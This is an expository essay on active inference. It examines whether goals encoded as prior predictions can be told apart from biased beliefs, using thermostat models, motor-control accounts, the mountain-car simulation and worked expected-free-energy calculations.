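# Goals as predictions in active inference, and whether a setpoint can be told from a biased belief

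## Setpoints, beliefs and prediction error: the background to the question

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and its own body, and it perceives and acts to keep its sensory input close to what the model predicts. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists simulations of navigation, reading, eye movements and addictive choice that are based on this idea.

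Active inference is unusual in treating goals as predictions. On this account, an animal that has to keep its body at 37 °C has a model in which a body temperature of 37 °C is highly probable. Cold is then a prediction error, which the animal can remove by shivering or walking to a fire. In ordinary speech, expecting is distinct from wanting, and a person can expect rain while wanting sunshine. If a theory writes both as probability distributions, someone who finds such a distribution inside an animal or a machine needs a way to decide whether it is a belief or a goal.

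### The parts of a control loop

A room thermostat is enough to state the puzzle. Its sensor, often a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, produces a reading. The device uses this reading to form a state estimate, its current value for the room's temperature. In a simple thermostat the estimate is just the reading, while a better one averages several readings or corrects for a draught. The dial holds the setpoint, the temperature to which the device returns the room after a disturbance such as an open window. The error signal is the setpoint minus the estimate. It drives the device's action, so the heater runs while the error is positive and stops when it reaches zero.

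Most people willing to use such words for a thermostat would call its setpoint a goal and its estimate of the room temperature a belief. A candle under the sensor makes the estimate false, so the heater stays off even though the room is cold. Turning the dial to 30 °C makes nothing false, even though the room is not yet at 30 °C, and the heater starts to warm it.

### From a prior to a prediction error

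Active inference describes the same loop with a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world (here the true temperature, x) and the observations they cause (the reading, o). The model has two factors. The prior, p(x), is the distribution over temperatures that the agent holds before the current reading arrives. The likelihood, p(o | x), gives the probability of each reading at each true temperature, so it describes the sensor. The word "generative", as Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016) explain in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, reflects the fact that one can run the model forwards: draw a temperature from the prior, feed it into the likelihood, and the result is a simulated reading. Bayes' rule runs the model backwards, from a reading to the temperatures that may have caused it:

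p(x | o) = p(o | x) p(x) / p(o)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the agent's distribution over temperatures once it has the reading.

The denominator causes the trouble. To compute p(o), the overall probability of the reading, an agent must sum over every state that could have produced it, and for a realistic model that sum is out of reach. The usual way round is to take a simpler distribution, q(x), and adjust it until it lies close to the posterior. Variational free energy is the quantity that the adjustment makes smaller:

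F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | o)] − ln p(o)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. The term −ln p(o) is called surprise. In this technical sense, surprise is large when the model gives the reading a low probability. Because D is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. An agent can use F because the formula can be rearranged to contain only q and the generative model, both of which the agent has.

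For Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions the formula becomes simple, and Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, derive it step by step. If q is narrow and sits around one best value μ, free energy reduces, up to a constant, to −ln p(o | μ) − ln p(μ). The logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance. So for a sensor that reports the true temperature plus noise, and a prior with mean m,

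F = ½ πₒ (o − μ)² + ½ πₚ (μ − m)² + constant

The first bracket is the sensory prediction error, the gap between the reading and the estimate. The second is the gap between the estimate and the prior mean. The weights πₒ and πₚ are precisions, or inverse variances, so a low-noise sensor has a high πₒ and a vague prior has a low πₚ.

Numbers make this easier to follow. Let the prior mean be 20 °C and both precisions 1, and leave out the constant.

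| Reading o | Estimate μ | Sensory term | Prior term | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 16 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While the reading stays at 16, the best estimate is 18. In general, the best estimate is the average of the reading and the prior mean, weighted by their precisions, (πₒ o + πₚ m) / (πₒ + πₚ). The remaining free energy is proportional to (o − m)², and no other estimate can reduce it. It reaches zero only in the last row of the table, which requires the heater to warm the room.

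An agent has two ways to reduce free energy. It can change its estimate, which is perception, or change the observation by acting. *Deep temporal models and active inference* explains that action is indispensable because beliefs cannot affect outcomes. Precision determines how much the agent relies on each. In Stephan and colleagues' model, a more precise prior suppresses belief updating and makes action more vigorous, so changing one weight can switch a system from learning to acting.

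### One number for the expected and the wanted

In the free-energy formula, the thermostat's setting is m, the mean of the prior. The central claim of active inference is that this one number has two roles. It is the temperature the agent expects before it has a reading, because it enters Bayes' rule as a prior. It is also the temperature at which the heater stops, because free energy reaches its minimum only when the reading equals m. Relabelling m from "expected" to "desired" changes none of the terms. Priorelli and Stoianov (2023) write in *Flexible intentions*, a model of how the brain guides the arm to a target, that "there is no difference between a desire and a belief". In optimal control, the engineering theory of best action, a designer normally writes a cost function that penalises bad states. *What is value*, a paper on decision theory, applies the same idea there by replacing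 cost functions with prior beliefs.

Stephan and colleagues apply the same idea to the body, defining a homeostatic setpoint as the mean of a prior belief about the states the body should inhabit. The variance of the prior represents the range the body can tolerate, which is very narrow for blood oxygen and wider for blood pressure. Their simulated reflex regulates a fictitious bodily variable with a prior mean of 1 and a prior precision of 1. When they push the variable away by 1.5, the reflex returns it with a force proportional to the prediction error multiplied by the prior precision. When they raise the prior mean to 2, the variable climbs to 2 without any disturbance. When they raise the precision to 4, the next correction is considerably faster.

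To get this behaviour, they had to clamp the reflex's prior so that readings don't change it. In ordinary perception, the posterior after one reading becomes the prior for the next, so a long run of readings at 16 would pull a mean of 20 down towards 16. It is less clear how many real goals are fixed in this way. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* suggests that goals linked to survival are probably hard-wired, while circumstantial ones can change.

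In a simulation by Buckley and colleagues, a false belief serves as an agent's goal. The agent lives on a line with a single heat source. It starts where the temperature is 20, and its desired temperature is 4. Its model encodes this desire only as a law of motion, under which its temperature drifts towards 4 on its own. The law is false as a description of the environment, because the temperature at each spot never changes and the agent stays put unless it moves itself. The simulation first holds the agent still. With equal confidence in its sensors and its model, the agent estimates a temperature somewhere between the sensed and desired values. At time 25 the simulation lets it act, and it moves away from the source until its sensors read 4. By then the estimate, the reading and the desired value agree.

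"Belief" is a technical term in active inference. Da Costa and colleagues use it to mean a probability distribution over some variable, as in Bayesian statistics, and not a belief in the everyday psychological sense. They describe a preference as an optimism bias in the agent's model, which assigns preferred sensations a higher probability than they would otherwise have. The mathematics is uncontroversial on this reading, but it remains open whether a distribution with this bias should count as a desire, a mistake, or both.

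### From cybernetics to active inference

The idea that purposeful behaviour is the correction of error is older than its Bayesian form. In the mid-twentieth century, cyberneticists used feedback to explain why some machines and animals appear to have goals. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued in the 1950s that an organism survives by keeping a few essential variables, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, within limits. His homeostat, a machine of four connected units, varied its own settings at random when its ordinary feedback failed, until it was stable again. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which links regulation closely to knowledge.

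William Powers brought control theory into psychology in 1973 with perceptual control theory. In his account, an organism compares a perceptual signal with an internal reference signal and acts to reduce the difference. Stephan and colleagues quote his summary that "control systems control what they sense, not what they do". Higher loops set the references for lower ones, so no level needs to specify a movement.

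Friston's free energy principle also drew on earlier work on inference. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, and in the 1990s Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used a function resembling free energy to train neural networks. Friston connected inference to survival by proposing that an organism persists by avoiding states that are improbable for its kind, as being out of water is for a fish, and that it does this by minimising free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Active inference is the part of this programme that deals with action.

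Historians of the idea usually start from Helmholtz, but the neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), starts from Ashby. On his reading, the organism's first need is to keep its essential variables in range, and perception follows from that need. He concludes that the theory may apply more naturally to interoception, the sensing of the body's interior, than to sight or hearing, because an unexpected level of blood oxygen is likely to be bad news, while an unexpected sight may be welcome. This seems right, and interoception is where a prior can most easily serve as a goal, since natural selection has made the usual levels of blood oxygen good ones. Treating a prior as a goal needs more defence when what is usual differs from what is good, as it does for a person in a cold house.

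Researchers dispute how close the two theories are. Baltieri and Buckley gave an active-inference reading even to the PID controller, the common industrial regulator that responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change (*PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, 2019). *PCT vs. FEP* (2025) includes an argument that Powers's theory is formally a subset of Friston's, but its model of how bacteria swim towards food needs none of the machinery specific to Friston's theory. The paper also cautions that the free energy principle is a way of describing systems, and that attributing an internal model to a system without careful experiment would be a category error. Fitting the equations is therefore not enough to show that a thermostat contains a prior.

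The Slate Star Codex post *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* treats the two theories as one paradigm with two vocabularies. Its glossary translates "prediction" as "set point" and "prediction error" as "deviation from set point". Its author prefers Powers's terms, those of perceptual control theory, because someone who steps outside in Antarctica predicts that they will be uncomfortably cold, and saying that they predict comfort strains the language. He acknowledges that predictive coding refers to an unconscious prediction at the level of neurons, which a reasoned forecast can contradict. This answers the objection, but it implies that a person can hold two predictions about the same temperature, only one of which behaves like a forecast.

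### Direction of fit and the setpoint criterion

Philosophers of mind call the difference illustrated by the candle and the dial "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world and is mistaken if it doesn't, so the belief should change. A desire sets a standard for the world, so an unsatisfied desire is not a mistake, and the remedy is to change the world. In active inference, either remedy can reduce a single mismatch between reading and prior. Perception revises the prior, action changes the reading, and the precisions determine which happens. Direction of fit then belongs to the process that removes the error, whereas in the philosophical account it belongs to the mental state. Much of the disagreement about the theory is over whether this change preserves the distinction between belief and desire.

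Control theory also suggests a way to look for goals from outside. The setpoint criterion is the proposal that an internal variable represents a goal if the system acts to remove deviations from it. It is most closely related to the Test for the Controlled Variable in Powers's theory, in which an experimenter disturbs a measurable quantity and compares the change with what would occur if nothing controlled it. If someone opens a window in a heated room and the temperature falls by less than expected from the heat loss, something is resisting the fall. This test identifies a controlled quantity in the world, while the setpoint criterion concerns the variable inside the controller that fixes where that quantity settles. The natural way to check the criterion is to alter that variable and see whether the behaviour follows.

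Some controllers have no such variable. Seth's example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that rise as a steam engine speeds up and so close its throttle. This keeps the engine's speed steady without any explicit prediction. The LessWrong post *re smtm negative feedback on negative feedback* makes the general point that feedback does not require a setpoint and a comparator, the part that subtracts one signal from another. A search for setpoints can therefore miss some forms of regulation.

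The more serious worry is that the search counts too many things as setpoints. If a system acts to make its predictions true, a mistaken prediction and a goal may look alike. For example, two heating controllers built on active inference might each have a precise prior around 20 °C, with learning switched off. An engineer gave the first its prior because the occupants like 20 °C. The second got its prior from faulty records, which put the building's usual temperature at 20 °C when it is really 14 °C. If someone opens a window, both run the heater until the room is back at 20 °C. If someone changes the stored number in either controller, the room temperature follows. Both controllers satisfy the criterion, although only the first was given its number as a target.

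Writers have taken four positions on whether a setpoint can be told from a biased belief. The boldest defenders of active inference hold that a goal is simply a prediction that action makes true, so there is no further fact for the criterion to miss. Others keep preferences in a distribution separate from the world model and rank plans by expected free energy. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes this quantity as the counterpart of variational free energy for choosing future behaviour. Critics object that one kind of state cannot be both a belief and a desire, because evidence ought to change beliefs but not desires. Researchers who favour control as inference, which finds actions by conditioning a probabilistic model on the agent doing well, would keep goals out of the world model altogether.

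## The view that a goal is a prediction which action makes true

Karl Friston, the philosopher Andy Clark and several collaborators hold that one kind of internal state, the prediction, is enough to explain both what an animal perceives and what it pursues. In their 2020 letter *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write that on this account there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) oppose the view in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, and illustrate it with a hungry rat. On this view, the rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later.

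Proponents describe the result as a "desert landscape", a theory of mind with no separate goals, drives or rewards. Friston, quoted by Yon and colleagues, says that "the landscape of explanations becomes progressively deserted" as the theory absorbs one construct after another, and he asks whether people should celebrate this or resist it. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who also defends the theory, calls an agent "self-evidencing" if it acts to gather evidence for its own model.

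The view is attractive partly because it is economical, but Van de Cruys and colleagues also claim that it explains more. To say that people give to charity because they want to act charitably is nearly circular, and it doesn't explain where the want came from. If a goal is a prediction, the ordinary ways an agent learns predictions can explain how it acquired the goal and why it later dropped it.

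### How a prediction moves an arm

The view's most detailed mechanism is for the control of movement. In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) contrast it with the standard account in computational motor control. In that account, the brain starts from a desired sensory state, such as the feel of a hand on a cup, and an inverse model works out the muscle commands that would produce it. A forward model receives a copy of those commands and predicts what the movement will feel like. Optimal control adds a cost function, which the brain minimises to find the best commands.

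Adams and colleagues keep only the forward direction, from movement to sensation. In their account, high regions of the cortex settle on a movement as a path through space, such as the hand's path to the cup. The generative model derives from this path the sensations that the movement would bring, including proprioceptive sensations, which come from the muscles, tendons and joints and inform the brain about the body's position. Motor cortex sends the proprioceptive predictions to the spinal cord, which compares them with signals from the muscle spindles, stretch receptors inside the muscles. The resulting prediction error excites the motor neurons, and the muscle contracts until the spindle signal matches the prediction. The predictions cover the whole course of the movement as well as its end.

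The spinal part of this process is the circuit that produces the knee jerk. When a doctor taps the tendon, the muscle stretches, the spindles fire, and the motor neurons contract the muscle until the spindles return to their earlier state. The tap changes the signal from the spindles while the prediction stays the same, whereas a voluntary movement begins with a change in the prediction, and the cord responds with the same kind of contraction. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* describes the descending prediction as a "set point" for the reflex. The setpoint criterion would therefore count that prediction as a goal, and few people would object.

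However, while the arm is at rest, the senses give good evidence that it is not moving, and an agent that updated on this evidence would give up its prediction of movement before the arm moved. In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) conclude that the brain has to lower the precision of sensory evidence during movement. They link this to the fact that people can hardly tickle themselves.

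The precision-weighted average from the thermostat example shows the size of the problem. Suppose the hand is 30 cm from the cup, so the reading is 0 and the prediction is 30. If sensation has nine times the precision of the prediction, the state estimate is 3 cm. The signal sent to the spinal cord is then only 3 cm ahead of the hand, and the reflex pulls weakly. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is 27 cm and the reflex pulls nine times as hard. In both cases the reading rises as the hand moves, and an unloaded hand eventually reaches the cup, but in the first case a modest load such as the weight of the arm can stop it well short.

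This comparison assumes that the reflex is equally sensitive in both cases. Adams and colleagues allow for this by putting prediction errors in two places with separate gains. Errors in the spinal cord drive movement, while errors higher up inform perception. They also describe the brain as raising the gain in the cord during movement. The brain could then reduce the gain on the evidence that would correct its estimate and still have a responsive reflex.

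With the second set of weights, an agent that has not yet moved estimates that its hand is 27 cm from its actual position. The philosopher Wanja Wiese argued in 2017 that such an agent systematically misrepresents its environment. Defenders of the theory can accept this. Priorelli and Stoianov, who work within it, write that what people perceive is "constantly biased toward our preferred states". On their account, the bias produces the movement, which then makes the world match the biased perception.

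### What the account saves, and the evidence for it

Motor cortex sends out a prediction of sensation, and the prediction error in the spinal cord drives the muscles, so no separate motor command is needed. Nor does the cortex need an inverse model to work out muscle commands from a desired position. That calculation is hard because many combinations of commands bring the hand to the same place, and it is much easier to predict the sensations that a given movement would cause. The cord still has to turn predicted sensations into muscle contractions, but this is almost trivial because it can change a stretch receptor's signal by contracting the muscle that contains the receptor.

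The third simplification, removing the cost function, is more doubtful. Adams and colleagues replace it with prior beliefs about the desired path, which must then rank the possible movements instead. They say little about where these priors come from, only that some are present from birth and most are learned.

Adams and colleagues' evidence is mainly anatomical. In the visual system, connections from lower to higher areas are focused and strongly drive their targets, while connections in the other direction are diffuse and mostly adjust their targets' activity. Motor cortex's descending connections should therefore be of the diffuse, adjusting type if they carry predictions, and of the driving type if they carry commands. Adams and colleagues find that they are mostly of the diffuse, adjusting type. In one experiment they cite, a drug that blocks fast, driving receptors suppressed 83% of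 the motor cortex neurons that responded to stimulation of sensory cortex, while a blocker of NMDA receptors, which can have an adjusting role, affected only 10%. For neurons that responded to stimulation of a higher motor area, each drug affected about 55%.

Adams and colleagues also cite a study in which stimulating one point in a monkey's motor cortex for half a second brought the arm to a particular place, whatever its starting position. The commands needed would differ with the starting position, so the stimulated cells seem to encode the goal. They acknowledge that such stimulation is not physiological, that there are uncomfortably few reports on the layered structure of motor connections, and that the layers where descending connections begin do not follow the pattern seen in the visual system. *Active inference and speech motor control*, from 2026, still lists the account as a matter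 of debate.

Even if all this evidence holds up, it doesn't show that goals are beliefs. It suggests only that motor cortex specifies outcomes and leaves control of the muscles to the spinal cord. Adams and colleagues discuss an older rival, threshold control theory, which agrees on that point but does not treat the descending signal as a prediction. Someone who thinks the signal is a target and involves no belief could accept nearly all of the anatomy.

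### A car that expects to reach the top

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) set out to show that an agent can solve a control problem using expectations, with no notion of reward. In the smaller of their demonstrations, an agent expects to move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping chaotic path, but its environment is one where anything left alone comes to rest at a single point. The agent's expectations are so precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, that sensory input can barely change its estimates. It therefore moves itself along the expected path, and it keeps to that path when the researchers push it.

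The main experiment uses the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. A car sits in a valley and has to park at the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so an agent that only moves towards its goal will fail. The car has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum.

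Friston and colleagues began by altering the landscape. They chose a desired density, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the parking place, and added forces that depended on the car's position and velocity. They adjusted these forces until a driverless car would settle into roughly that distribution. There, the car would first move away from the parking place and then be carried up to it.

They then put an untrained agent into this landscape for 16 trials and switched off its ability to act. On each trial a random push, which the agent knew about, sent the car off course, and the added forces brought it back. The agent already had the right form of equation for the car's motion, and it learned parameters close to those of the altered landscape. It had learned how a car moves there, and its model contained nothing about action.

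For the test, Friston and colleagues removed the added forces, switched action on and switched learning off. The car backed away from the goal, gathered momentum and climbed the hill. It then needed a small constant force to keep it from sliding back down, because the parking place is not a point of rest in the ordinary landscape. A smoothly varying disturbance, like a strong wind, had very little effect because the agent's actions cancelled it.

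When Friston and colleagues lowered the precision of the learned expectations in steps, the car first rocked back and forth and built up excess momentum. At lower values it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it could not overcome gravity. They compare this with the reduced movement in Parkinson's disease, on the hypothesis that dopamine encodes precision.

The researchers supplied the goal by writing the target into a density, which fixed the forces that shaped what the agent learned. Friston and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they did all the hard work in building the landscape, and answer that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". They suggest it may even be a category error to speak of the agent optimising a policy, because it only needs to optimise its model of the world.

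This is a fair account of the algorithm, which never computes a reward or a value, but it makes the car an awkward example of a goal. The agent has an accurate description of a landscape that it has left. That description is out of date in the test landscape, and it works as a goal because the agent can act but can no longer learn. If the agent had spent its 16 trials in the ordinary valley, it would presumably have come to expect to be at the bottom and acted to stay there. The car is in the same position as the heating controller whose setting came from faulty records.

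Friston and colleagues mention that it would be interesting to see the agent adapt to the ordinary landscape, but they did not allow it to, so the simulation does not show how long the expectation would have lasted. Some evidence of the ordinary hill would have counted against it, though successful action would also have hidden much of that evidence. In a later version of the task, in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011), the agent receives a cost function and finds its goal almost immediately. There too, the target comes from outside the agent. For animals, Friston and colleagues say that evolution supplies the target, and that in nature there is no desired density beyond the states that make an animal the kind of thing it is.

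### Optimistic priors for bodily needs

An animal that learned only from experience would come to expect hunger during a famine. To explain why animals still look for food, defenders of the view turn to optimistic priors. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone, who are critics of the idea, give full bellies, stable blood glucose and adequate hydration as examples of what such an agent predicts. Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that the body's model includes an expectation of adequate glucose throughout a famine, so hunger produces a persistent prediction error that the animal can remove by foraging. They offer this partly as an answer to the dark-room problem, the objection that an agent which avoids prediction error should hide in a dark, predictable room.

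An ordinary prior would not work as a goal, because the agent would revise it to fit its observations. Suppose an agent expects a glucose level of 5 millimoles per litre, every reading is 3, and the initial expectation has the same precision as one reading. After one reading, the expectation falls to 4. After nine, it is 3.2, and most of the error that would have made the agent seek food is gone. If the initial expectation is instead a thousand times as precise as a reading, nine readings lower it by less than 0.02. The error stays almost at its full size, and eating is the only effective way to remove it.

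High precision thus plays the role that strength of desire plays in everyday explanation. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that some homeostatic predictions are precise from birth, that habits become precise through repetition, and that people adopt other precise expectations from parents or peers. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations are temporarily more precise than those about the body.

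Some of these priors can be revised. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, finds out that she is not that good, and updates, so a goal-like prior becomes belief-like. They call direction of fit "a constant negotiation", whose outcome depends on how confident the agent is that its own actions can bring about the expected state. On this view, whether a prior is a goal or a belief is a matter of degree and can change during a person's life.

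The word "optimistic" is misleading in one respect. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that one can wish for pessimistic outcomes, and that an agent whose characteristic state was to sit in the dark would be just as "optimistic" about darkness. This is correct, since nothing in the equations marks an outcome as good. A sufficiently precise prior for low glucose would make an animal starve itself, just as the usual prior makes it eat.

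*An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) uses the term in a second sense, modelling optimism as a precise belief that the environment offers good outcomes. Its example is a person who expects to catch a fish but lives by a polluted river where all the fish have died. This belief may well lead the person to go fishing, but fishing cannot make it true. The glucose prior is different because the animal can usually fulfil it.

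### Desires as counterfactual predictions

The reflex and the glucose prior concern the agent's present state, but many desires concern things that are far off or merely possible. According to Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Clark (2020) accounts for these by treating a desire as a counterfactual prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. The agent predicts, counterfactually, that it is already in the desired state. The mismatch between this prediction and its actual state is a prediction error, which action removes. Clark describes desires as "varying forms and time-scales of prediction", and their relative precision determines how strongly each one motivates the agent.

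Such a prediction resembles a belief because it forecasts the consequences of an action, and a desire because it disposes the agent to bring them about. The proposal also extends the theory from reflexes to planning without adding a new kind of state.

This account relies on precision to distinguish desires from other predictions, but precision cannot do that if it means confidence in a conditional. A person at a desk can be equally confident that she would be drinking coffee if she went to the kitchen and that there would be a stain if she tipped the coffee on the floor. Both conditionals are true, but she wants only the first outcome. Precision has to mean something like the weight that the agent gives to an outcome when it decides what to do, and a critic will call that weight a preference. Clark can reply that it is still a parameter of a prediction. They would then disagree about whether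 a parameter with this role is enough to make something a desire.

### What "belief" means here, and what would count against the view

A starving person does not think she is well fed, and the view does not require her to. The prediction that she is well fed is unconscious and can contradict what she knows. "Belief" is a technical term here, and in Priorelli and Stoianov's model it refers to the mean of a Gaussian. But the distribution must still act as a prior, pulling the estimate of the present towards itself. Otherwise, calling goals beliefs would only be a matter of labelling.

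As evidence against the view, Yon and colleagues point to people who correct a reach in mid-course when something disturbs it. This suggests that people can perceive where their hand is while wanting it somewhere else, and a single state could not represent both. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish belief from desire, and object only to the claim that no level does.

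Yon and colleagues also cite drug addiction, in which people can expect a substance to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. This evidence is weaker, because Yon and colleagues themselves describe the compulsion as resting on expectations about one's own future actions. A defender can therefore answer that the person has two predictions about different things. That answer makes the theory somewhat less simple, because one prediction now has the role of a desire and the other does not.

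The motor account is more open to refutation. Adams and colleagues argue that cells which predict imminent sensations for the spinal cord cannot also explain the delayed signals that arrive in the cortex, so these cells should send no branches to sensorimotor cortex or to the part of the thalamus that serves movement. They found no evidence of such branches, and clearly demonstrating that they exist would damage the theory.

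Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the general view is also highly testable. Once a researcher has defined an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from the attempt to minimise long-term prediction error. Two organisms with the same predictions and precisions but different pursuits would then refute the view. The test works only if the researcher fixes the expectations and their precisions before watching the behaviour, which is hard to do, as the case of the hunger striker shows. Unless someone can independently measure the precision of her political expectations, the claim that they are more precise than her bodily ones adds nothing to the observation that she refuses food.

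## The view that preferences are a separate distribution beside the world model

An optimistic prior works as a goal only as long as evidence doesn't correct it, and the less it responds to evidence, the more wrong the agent can be about its own situation. Since 2015, many active-inference models have instead stored what the agent wants in a separate table, the preference distribution, which gives an outcome a higher probability the more the agent wants it. The world model then holds only what the agent has learned about its surroundings.

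The design comes from *Active Inference and Epistemic Value* (2015), by Friston, Rigoli and colleagues. Junker and colleagues believe this was the first version of the theory in which an agent tries to reduce future prediction errors as well as present ones. Unlike a thermostat, an agent choosing between two doors needs this foresight, because it has to compare what it would find behind each door before opening either.

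### The A, B and C matrices

These models divide time into steps and the world into a finite number of states. At each step the world is in one hidden state, and the agent receives one observation and takes one action. Such a model is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent has to infer the state from its observations.

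The world model consists mainly of two sets of numbers. Matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state, with one column per state, and each column adds up to 1. It has the same role as the likelihood in the thermostat example. The B matrices, one for each action, contain the probability of each next state given the present state. Da Costa and colleagues add a list D, the agent's belief about its starting state.

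The preference distribution is usually called C. It is a single list of probabilities over either observations or states. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write it as P* and apply it to states. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) use a capital C for a prior over paths and a lower-case c for the preferences.

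For example, an agent might be in a corridor with two doors, each leading to a room with a lamp that shines red or blue. According to the agent's B matrices, the left door leads to a red room with probability 0.2 and the right door with probability 0.6. Its A matrix gives it perfect colour vision, so in a red room it observes red with probability 1. Its preference distribution, C, assigns 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue.

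### One cycle of inference and choice

The agent first infers the present state, without using C. It starts from the state it expected, which comes from D at the first step and from B afterwards, and uses Bayes' rule to combine this with the likelihood of the new observation under A. If the agent gives two states equal probability, and each state produces its own typical observation only 60% of the time, one observation raises the probability of the matching state to 0.6.

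Next, the agent predicts the outcomes of every plan it is considering, including those it will never carry out. A plan, also called a policy, is a sequence of actions. For each plan, the agent runs its state estimate forward through the B matrices and then through A. This produces Q(o | π), the distribution of outcomes o that it expects if it follows plan π.

The agent then gives each plan a score, the expected free energy G, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

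P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′))

The sum runs over all the plans, so the probabilities add up to 1. A lower score makes a plan more probable, and no plan has zero probability. The agent acts, receives a new observation and begins again.

Once the agent has a history of observations, it also takes into account how well each plan fits that history. Torresan and colleagues do this by adding the plan's variational free energy to its expected free energy before applying the softmax. In the corridor, the agent has so far seen nothing that depends on the choice of door, so with exact inference the extra term is the same for both plans and cancels.

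### Risk, ambiguity and the two doors

The expected free energy of a one-step plan is

G(π) = D[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

The first term, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is the expected entropy of the observation. The entropy H measures how unpredictable the observation would be if the state s were known, and E averages this over the states the plan may lead to. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. If it is still learning A or B, two further terms lower the score of plans that would teach it about them.

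There is no ambiguity in the corridor, because the colour of the room determines the observation. That leaves risk:

risk(L) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.363 nats

risk(R) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The softmax exponentiates the two values, giving exp(−1.363), about 0.256, and exp(−0.311), about 0.733, so the agent goes right with probability 0.733 / (0.733 + 0.256), or about 0.74.

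If the lamp behind the right-hand door is replaced with one that flickers at random and is red 60% of the time, the agent still predicts red with probability 0.6, so the risk of going right is unchanged. The uncertainty now comes from A instead of B, because the agent knows which state it will be in but the state doesn't determine what it will see. This adds an ambiguity of 0.673 nats, the entropy of a 60–40 split.

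| Right-hand lamp | Plan | Predicted red | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | L | 0.2 | 1.363 | 0 | 1.363 | 0.26 |
| Steady | R | 0.6 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.74 |
| Flickering | L | 0.2 | 1.363 | 0 | 1.363 | 0.41 |
| Flickering | R | 0.6 | 0.311 | 0.673 | 0.984 | 0.59 |

Friston and colleagues use a second form of the same score in the 2025 paper, in which a plan does well if it has a high expected value and a high expected information gain. Value is the logarithm of an outcome's probability under C. Going right has an expected value of −0.984. With the steady lamp, the agent also learns from the colour which kind of room it has entered. This information gain of 0.673 nats lowers G to 0.311. With the flickering lamp, the colour provides no information about the state, and G stays at 0.984.

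Risk measures the distance between C and the distribution of outcomes expected under a plan, so an agent with this C does not simply want as much red as possible. A plan that brought red nine times in ten would have a risk of zero, while a plan that was certain to bring red would have a risk of ln(1/0.9), about 0.105.

### A forecast and a preference in the same units

The probability of red is 0.6 under Q if the agent goes right, and 0.9 under C. Q represents what the agent expects and C represents what it wants, so a difference between them is not an error.

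An outsider can change C or B without changing the other. If C becomes red 0.1 and blue 0.9, the risk of going left falls to 0.044 nats and that of going right rises to 0.751. The agent now goes left with probability 0.67, but its forecast for each door does not change. If someone rewires the lamps and lets the agent learn from experience, B changes but C does not.

This architecture can also distinguish the two heating controllers that both satisfied the setpoint criterion. The engineer would put the occupants' wish into the first controller's C and the faulty records into the second controller's D or B. Readings of 14 °C would soon correct the second controller, which would then turn on the heater only if its C favoured warmth. Anyone able to read the matrices could therefore tell the goal from the mistaken belief.

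The agent also has an overall expectation of red, which is its forecast for each door weighted by the probability that it chooses that door. In the original example this is 0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.50. So the agent expects red about half the time, while the probability of red in its C is 0.9.

### Whether C holds beliefs or desires

Proponents of active inference nevertheless describe C as a kind of belief. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in their textbook *Active Inference* (2022) that their approach "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief" (quoted in Junker et al.). They acknowledge that this will look strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning, which separates the two. In 2025, Friston and colleagues still stated that preferred outcomes "are prior beliefs".

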